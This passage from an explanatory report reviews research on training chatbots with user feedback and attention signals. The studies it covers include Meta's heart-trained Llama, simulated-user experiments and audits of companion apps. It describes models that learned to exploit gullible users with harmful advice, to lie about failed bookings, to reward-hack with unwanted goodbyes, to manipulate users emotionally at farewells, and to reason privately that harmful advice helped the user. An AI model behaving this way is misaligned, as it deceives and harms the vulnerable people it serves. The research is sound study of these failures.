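More recent tests cover some of the harms that OpenAI connected with sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users adapted to the model's answers over long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The tests measured how many of the model's messages complied with OpenAI's safety policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. The smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results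 don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

According to the card, Astra was also much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mislead users about its work, for example by not mentioning that a search tool was broken. That is a form of honesty, but a model that reports its own work accurately can still overpraise the woman's bakery plan.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less excessive flattery. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives some of the other results, scored out of 100.

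| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers to health questions | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The update changed length and tone together, so the results don't show that removing flattery makes a model less accurate. Shorter answers have less room for the details that earn points on health tests, even when scores are adjusted for length. Length wouldn't explain the increase in factual errors, but some other part of the update might. An ablation would help identify the cause, as it would for the April update.

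Infobae also cites the technology site Mixed, which noticed that OpenAI's release note gave no example conversations and no comparative results for flattery. Even if the new version pays fewer compliments, it may agree with users' mistakes as often as before, and Sun and Wang's participants trusted this less obvious kind of flattery.

OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, its standard for how its models should behave. Tom's Guide reports that the new version drops most of the detailed style instructions and asks the model to adapt its tone to each person's preferences. It also lists honesty among the model's core values. Adapting to preferences can conflict with honesty when a user prefers praise. The result will depend on whether the model learns in training to adjust only its tone for such a user or also its judgment of her plan.

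## What does a chatbot learn from hearts and thumbs-up?

Meta has published a controlled comparison for hearts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the reward model for hearts, then tested all three on Meta AI users. OpenAI's account of the April update includes no comparison of this kind.

### Three versions of one chatbot

All three versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training repeatedly picked the best of four responses to each prompt and made responses like it more likely, with a KL penalty. It used one set of prompts for helpfulness, another for safety, and a third, taken from real users, for hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The versions differed in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

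The researchers first checked that the reward model could predict hearts. It scored messages that had received a heart higher than messages that hadn't about 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in A/B tests.

In the new A/B test, each version answered about a million prompts. The last three rows of the table come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

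| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

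Meta assigned users to the versions at random, so this is strong evidence that training on hearts leads users to give more hearts. The larger increase has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The smaller increase, 9.7%, has an interval of 0.7% to 19%, which barely excludes no effect. Both intervals are calculated as if prompts were independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger and the smaller increase could be partly or wholly due to chance.

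### Cheerfulness and goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone: the heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The shift also showed up in sentiment scores from a separate program. When a user expressed gratitude, the original version wished them a wonderful day, while a heart-trained one wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length hardly changed, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts.

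The version with the heaviest weight on hearts also overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. Training led to reward hacking and made such messages about four times as common, whether or not the user was leaving.

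These goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. They became about two percentage points more common, so even if the extra ones earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Goodbyes that nobody wanted would presumably earn fewer hearts. Most of the increase must have come from the warmer tone or from changes that the researchers didn't measure.

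Hearts can mislead a reward model in this way because each one goes to a single message, with no other answer to the same prompt to compare. The model therefore has to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the user's mood. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomly keeping one response from each pair in Anthropic's public preference data and labelling it good or bad. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. But because the choice was random, the prompt did not help predict the label, whereas in real conversations a grateful message from the user is a sign that a heart is likely.

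Both heart-trained versions also ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often. Rewarding a chatbot for continued conversations could instead teach it to ask these questions more often. In the April update to GPT-4o, approval and return visits favoured the same version, but hearts and continued conversations seem to favour different endings to a message.

It is less clear whether hearts also taught the chatbot to agree with its users, because Han and colleagues didn't test for sycophancy. A heart-trained chatbot would probably respond more enthusiastically to the woman's bakery plan, but it could still point out that her budget doesn't add up. However, although users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to discourage false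 praise.

### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the scores are on the scale of the preference formula, the heavily trained version's fall of 0.25 means annotators would prefer its answer to the original's about 44% of the time. They would prefer the lightly trained version's answer to the original's about 48% of the time.

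The reward model for hearts also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers had little success filtering such cases out of the reward model's training data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose by about 1.4 percentage points. The rise was no larger with the heavier weight on hearts than with the lighter one, and the paper gives no margins of error, so part of it may be noise. False refusals fell slightly in both versions.

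### Do more hearts bring people back?

Meta chose hearts partly because they were linked with retention. Each 10-percentage-point increase in hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, including how often they generated images.

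This adjustment can't remove every difference between users, and training can also break the link between hearts and satisfaction. A goodbye at the end of a good conversation is a sign that the user enjoyed it, but a chatbot that says goodbye early may get a heart without providing a good conversation.

Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the effect on retention would be tiny. The 28% increase took hearts from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. If every 10-point increase raised the odds of staying by 8%, this one would raise them by about 0.02%. Any real effect on retention would probably come from the change in the answers, which could raise or lower it.

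The experiment doesn't show that optimising hearts raises retention. The live test could have checked this directly, but the paper reports only the rate of hearts. It lists retention among the signals to explore in future work, and describes such long-term signals as potentially much harder to predict from a chatbot's responses.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Meta's test couldn't show how far a chatbot would go to please people whose approval is easy to exploit, and training one on vulnerable users to find out would be unethical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The study is older and used small models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

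Another language model played the users. It read each conversation, took the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them and repeated the process. About 130,000 invented opening situations supplied the conversations, in four settings:

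| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
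| Asking political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. The original model had been safety-trained and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable in most of the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

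The therapy and political settings fit the hypothesis, since approval taught the chatbot to validate and agree. The booking setting fits less well. Those users rewarded a lie because they couldn't see that the booking had failed, not because they enjoyed praise. The chatbot sometimes steered people away from booking by raising a worry, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" So an approval signal can also reward mild discouragement if it keeps the user from discovering a failure.

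Williams and colleagues built the exploitable ratings into their simulation, and they acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The results therefore show what training can do with such ratings, but not how common they are. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others as evidence from real people. It found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

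### Finding the gullible minority

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting exploitable. Background profiles described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

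If a chatbot can't tell users apart, bad advice increases its total reward only when the gain from gullible users exceeds the loss from everyone else. If 2% of users are gullible, the gain from each would have to be more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. If profiles let the chatbot tell users apart, it can avoid that loss by giving bad advice only to the gullible ones, however few they are.

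The chatbot can learn to exploit gullible users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In one variation, the profiles differed only in that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit the gullible users even faster. The word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another variation, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to judge users from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

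In an online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of examples from gullible users probably matters more than their share. This would make large services more vulnerable, because even a tiny proportion of their users is many people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 300,000 conversations. Not all of these people would reward harmful advice, but the thumbs-up data for Claude suggest that some users approve of answers they may later regret.

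### Remedies that partly failed

The researchers added ordinary safety examples to each round of training, but this barely helped, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer without treating vulnerable users much better. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on those tests. OpenAI has promised to test new models for sycophancy, but its tests may therefore miss this kind of harm unless they include the user details that trigger it.

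The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some settings but failed in others. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The remaining conversations included mild encouragement that users had rated above neutral advice, and the chatbot seems to have extrapolated from this to the extreme cases. In the booking setting, the filter removed the lies but not the attempts to talk people out of booking, so the chatbot learned to discourage booking instead.

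Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers asked trained models to reason in private before answering, the models nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user. One profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model still reasoned that the drug was in the user's interest and that the doctors were wrong.

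### What later simulations found

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gullible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other half. Larger models exploited gullible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

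The therapy chatbot's instructions said it was a therapist and described the user's vulnerability, whereas the advice chatbot had to infer from the user's writing how much she wanted validation. Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they also seem better at detecting and exploiting a wish for reassurance, such as the one the woman with the bakery plan would show in her writing.

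Safety training explains much of why the larger models did less harm. Two models without it exploited gullible therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, although they were the same size as chatbots that did little or no harm. Safety training has this effect because Eshuijs and colleagues trained their models by comparing five answers to the same prompt, and training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best conversations from a large pool, so one rare harmful answer can have more influence.

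However, one model with 4 billion parameters that initially treated both groups of therapy users alike ended up exploiting the gullible users more than the two smallest models in its family did. Most existing safety tests failed to predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted harm well in the advice setting.

In the follow-up's therapy and advice settings, responses that asked the user a question earned higher simulated ratings, while Meta's heart-trained versions asked fewer follow-up questions. Ratings and hearts are different signals, and the topics differed too, but simulated approval can't substitute for every kind of real approval. All 11 models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

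Chatbots can also learn to please groups that most people would not call gullible. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) simulated approval from survey answers by Democrats and Republicans. They trained one copy of each model on feedback that was 90% Democratic and another on feedback that was 90% Republican. The two copies then chose different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. On average, each copy's answers leaned towards its own audience.

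Mixing the two audiences' feedback largely removed this difference, cutting disagreement between the copies from 32% of questions to 4% in a single run with a very small model. But a single model can also learn to tell the audiences apart. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, a version of Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly 19–24% of the questions, while Qwen, a smaller model, did so on only 3–4%.

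## What does a chatbot learn when it is trained to hold attention?

If training on attention signals makes a system more alarming in any setting, it should do so for a chatbot that learns from long conversations and return visits. Companion and character apps are the natural place to look for this effect, because people use them for company or entertainment and the companies count a long conversation as a success. Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, and Meta have both published results from real users. Neither company used attention signals as the main reward for training its chatbot, so the results are harder to interpret than those of Meta's experiment with hearts.

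### Rewarding longer conversations

Users of the Chai app talk to characters who play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to make these characters more engaging. A small model wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. This method, called best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

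The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking, defined as sending at least two more messages after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would press a button to get a different reply. Pressing that button is a judgement on the reply, so avoiding it is closer to earning approval than to holding attention. A third predicted whether a reply would both keep the user talking and avoid a button press. The researchers tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

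| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user would keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept people talking made conversations much longer, but selecting replies that people didn't reject increased return visits about twice as much. Each return figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so this difference is probably real, though it comes from a single test. It supports Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to track whether people return as well as how long they stay. It also means that conversation length and return visits, though both signals of attention, can favour different chatbots.

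Chai also asked users to rate a small share of replies from one to four stars. Selecting for replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while selecting for four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues take this to mean that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

Conversation length also depends on how quickly the chatbot replies. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. The researchers didn't analyse how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones, so their results show that selection can hold people's attention but not which habits it favoured. The results also need caution because the paper still has placeholders where some of the figures should be.

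### Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues worked with a larger model and tracked its tone as well as its use. The model runs AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

The team compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each side. It used two measures of engagement, both of them attention signals:

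$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of the test's periods in which user $i$ was active, and $S_i$ is that user's total use. Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and depth measures how much active users use them. Depth can fall even when nobody loses interest. If ten people send 20 messages each and a new version attracts two more who send two each, the average falls from 20 to 17.

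Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised both breadth, by up to 8.8%, and depth, by up to 19.4%. Version 14 produced the 8.8% gain, along with an 11.2% gain in depth. Meta published only relative changes and didn't specify what it counted as use. If the periods were days and the average person had used the characters two days a week, an 8.8% gain would raise that to about 2.2 days.

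Users were assigned at random, so the gains are good evidence that the new versions held attention better. But some of the improvement came from images. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In version 10, the characters began to add images without being asked, which contributed to a further gain of 2.1%.

### What the characters learned from

Meta judged each version of its chatbot by how much people used it, but the main reward in training came from a preference model trained on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging.

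Users' reactions had a smaller part in training. Other models learned from real conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking or give a thumbs-up. To build new training examples, the team generated several replies to real users' messages, ranked them partly by these two predictions, and kept the best one if it scored highly enough. The predictions therefore influenced which examples the chatbot learned from, but they were never the reward in reinforcement learning.

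An annotator's choice between two replies is an approval signal, but these annotators were judging what would hold someone's attention. Globig and colleagues' trust buttons showed how much the question people are asked when they give approval can matter. An annotator who prefers a calm, accurate reply might still choose a livelier one as more engaging. Meta's characters therefore learned from a mixture of signals, and any change in their behaviour could have come from the annotators, the predicted reactions or the choice of versions.

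### How version 12 failed

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. It left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%, although it had looked like the best version yet on one of Meta's measures.

Before a release, the team calculated how often its reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% according to the reward model trained on users' conversations, but only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal test conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had put too much emphasis on the first model's score and had produced replies that this model overrated. The theory of reward training predicts much the same result when optimisation is heavy.

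Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team later changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. But version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%, so emoji use can't fully explain the failure. Afterwards, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60%, with 65% as the limit, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

The failure shows that training a chatbot to score well on a model that predicts users' attention may not make it more engaging to real users. Live tests can detect this kind of failure, but not a harmful habit that does hold people's attention.

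### Did the characters become more negative?

The characters became more cheerful from version 1 to version 15, with the share of replies that a language model judged positive in sentiment rising from about 45% to 60%. The share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. False refusals, in which a character refuses a harmless request, fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. Replies stayed short, at roughly 50 to 65 tokens (words or parts of words), so the characters didn't hold people's attention by talking more.

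These results are weak evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which any system optimised for attention learns the negativity that headline clicks reward. The evidence is weak because annotators supplied the main reward and the developers kept correcting habits they disliked. The team tracked preachiness as a fault, so the decline may be due as much to deliberate correction as to users' reactions.

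A chatbot's tone can also change without any reward for the change. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so using emoji couldn't raise the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation and exaggerating it. Some of the added cheerfulness could have spread in the same way.

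Positive sentiment is also different from flattery, since a cheerful character could still tell the woman that the rent for her bakery is too high.

### Why Meta didn't reward users' reactions directly

Nie and colleagues decided against using reinforcement learning to reward predicted thumbs-ups or continued conversations because they thought a chatbot could earn a high score without giving better replies. Using it would have made a cleaner experiment.

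Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where friendly phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A reward for thumbs-ups would therefore favour these phrases, as the reward for hearts did in Meta's other experiment. Users also tended to ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A chatbot trained on those reactions could learn to give long answers when it should first ask what the user means.

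The context of each reaction caused two other problems. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the activity without assessing the reply's quality. The reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Despite these problems, versions that scored well on one signal mostly scored well on the others. In a small study, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-ups both correlated strongly with the preference model's scores, and both generally rose from version 7 to version 12. This resembles the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the same version did better on both approval and return visits. But the correlations in the study are between models' predictions, and version 12, at the end of the upward trend,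 failed to increase actual use.

Approval and attention signals can rate a whole conversation the same way but score its last message differently. When a user says goodnight and leaves, a warm reply may get a thumbs-up even though the conversation ends. Chai's method marked the last replies in every conversation as failures, whatever the user's reason for leaving. A chatbot trained on this signal could learn to treat letting a user leave as a mistake.

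### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it has just thought of the perfect name for her bakery. She asks what it is. The company records that the conversation continued, although the chatbot could have included the name in that reply.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for this kind of behaviour in six companion apps. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

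The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged the companions' replies, 200 from each app, and counted a reply as manipulative if it used emotional pressure or ignored the goodbye to keep the user there.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
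| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

The researchers next tested whether these answers keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these messages, imagined they were using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results and how common each tactic was among the manipulative answers in the apps.

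| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physically or verbally restraining the user | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
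| Suggesting that it is too early to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Saying that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral farewell did. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the messages caused the difference. The most effective one, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked through curiosity, much like an Upworthy headline that leaves out the key detail. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

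People who stayed weren't necessarily enjoying themselves. Curiosity and anger explained the extra use, while differences in enjoyment or guilt didn't. Of the participants whose replies to a manipulative message the researchers analysed, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the companion's message had just described grabbing them by the arm.

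A system that learns from continued conversations would count all of these replies as successes. Anger increased the number of messages people sent but not the time they spent, so a reward for messages would encourage provocation more than a reward for time would. People direct this anger at the chatbot, unlike outrage in a political feed. Some tactics, such as guilt and restraint, also increased people's intention to stop using the app, so a reward for return visits might discourage those tactics. It would be less likely to discourage the teasing message, which kept people longest without increasing their intention to leave.

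### Did attention training cause the manipulative farewells?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' manipulative farewells came from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning. Their results give some reasons to doubt that the apps learned these tactics mainly from attention signals. If they had, the most effective tactic should have become common, but the two least effective tactics made up more than half of the manipulative answers. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative answers among the five apps that used these tactics, although its researchers had published a method for rewarding continued conversations.

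Neither comparison is decisive. The experiment tested one message for each tactic on people who had just met the companion, and guilt may work better on someone who has talked to it for months. It is also not known whether Chai still used its 2023 method at the time of the audit. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those characters may have been designed to be possessive. A language model that has learned from fiction can also write a clingy goodbye without having been rewarded for it.

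The experiments show what a reward for continued conversation would favour, and the audit shows that companion apps already behave similarly. To test whether training causes this behaviour, researchers would still have to train a chatbot on continued conversations and compare its answers to goodbyes before and after.

### When people want more of what they like less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people can want to repeat an experience they no longer enjoy. Return visits may therefore not be a safer target than conversation length, even though people can choose not to come back. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether liking and wanting diverge when chatbots try to form a relationship with the user.

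The researchers made five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens one kind of behaviour. The vector controlled relationship-seeking, which included joking, expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in getting closer to the user. In the main trial, 1,996 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the others debated government policy.

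The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from about 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, and faster for warmer ones |
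| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, and faster for warmer ones |

Over the weeks, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, especially with the warm versions. At the end of the trial, people who had talked to a warm version were also 5.8 points more likely to plan to seek AI companionship, but they showed no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

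Individual responses varied widely around these averages. About 45% of participants came to like and want the chatbot more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this second pattern. The estimate was one in 11 when the warm version discussed emotional topics and the cold version discussed policy.

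This is strong evidence that a warm style affects attachment, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and followed people for a month. The evidence that wanting grows over time is weaker. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the end of the trial. Because the researchers also paid people to attend every session, the trial can't show whether people who were free to stay away would have returned to the warm version more often.

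In the study's one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People were most likely to say goodbye to a moderately warm version, but the warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version got more than expected.

Engagement, attachment and plans for future companionship all peaked with the moderately warm version, not the warmest one. A chatbot trained to hold attention might therefore settle on moderate warmth instead of becoming ever more intimate. In the researchers' comparison of 100 models from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to that peak.

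Kirk and colleagues steered the chatbot directly and didn't train it on any feedback, so the trial can't show which signal produces this style. They suspect approval is partly responsible. Developers usually collect people's preferences after a single conversation, and the warm versions had their largest advantage in the first conversation. If the researchers are right, approval signals can teach a chatbot to encourage attachment even if nobody rewards it for return visits.

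### Outrage, flattery or attachment?

The hypothesis predicts that a chatbot optimised for attention would become more negative or threatening. Meta's characters became more positive instead, but Nie and colleagues list no measure of outrage among their checks. A character could encourage a user's anger at a sister or a former partner, and its replies might still count as positive because it is warm towards the user herself. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine the content of the chosen replies.

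Flattery is a more likely result, though the evidence is indirect. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered chatbot on a standard set of questions, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Those settings were more extreme than any in the month-long trial, and the test measured the chatbot's answers, not people's reactions to them. Still, if rewarding a chatbot for attention makes it warmer, that could also make it more sycophantic, even if users never rate a reply. Meta's list of checks includes emoji, preachiness and walls of text but not sycophancy, so we can't tell from its results whether its characters became more sycophantic.

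The two companies' papers also don't report whether users became attached to the more engaging versions. Longer conversations and more frequent visits could reflect attachment, but they could also reflect better jokes, fewer refusals and the new pictures. Meta could learn more by having the old versions answer the same set of messages and scoring the replies for flattery, hostility towards other people and attempts to keep the user talking. That would show which of these behaviours increased along with use. To find out whether attention signals caused the increase, Meta would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without those signals.

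## What besides the feedback channel decides which bias is exploited?

Meta's AI characters became more cheerful while the company selected versions that held attention, and likes on Twitter encouraged outrage. The feedback channel alone predicts neither result. Researchers have studied four other possible influences: how much thought people put into their reactions, what the system has to write and for whom, how the model behaved before the feedback, and who judges its answers.

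### Quick and careful choices

The woman who clicked on the tap-water headline probably decided in a second, but she may have thought for longer before approving the answer about her bakery. Attention signals tend to be less deliberate than approval signals, so haste could explain a bias that looks like an effect of attention. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether haste matters. They studied people's tendency to favour their own group (by race, gender or religion) rather than negativity or flattery.

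In their model, the probability that someone clicks on an item is

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-bg)}}.$$

Here $u$ is how much the person wants the item, and $g$ is 1 if the item comes from someone outside their group and 0 otherwise. The bias $b$ is larger when people choose quickly. If $u = 1$, the person clicks on an own-group item 73% of the time. They click on an equally wanted out-group item 69% of the time when $b = 0.2$ and 62% when $b = 0.5$ (invented values). A ranker given only the clicks will estimate that the person wants out-group items less.

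For the laboratory test, participants chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this wasn't much time, and saw a clock count down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Both groups gave the same kind of signal, a choice of films, so the feedback channel did not vary.

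The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. They ran the experiment with 981 Americans and again with 753 white men. The table gives the advantage of own-group recommendations.

| | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, people's choices | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| First experiment, algorithm's ranking | About 1 place | 2.7 places |
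| Second experiment, people's choices | 0.8 points (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Second experiment, algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

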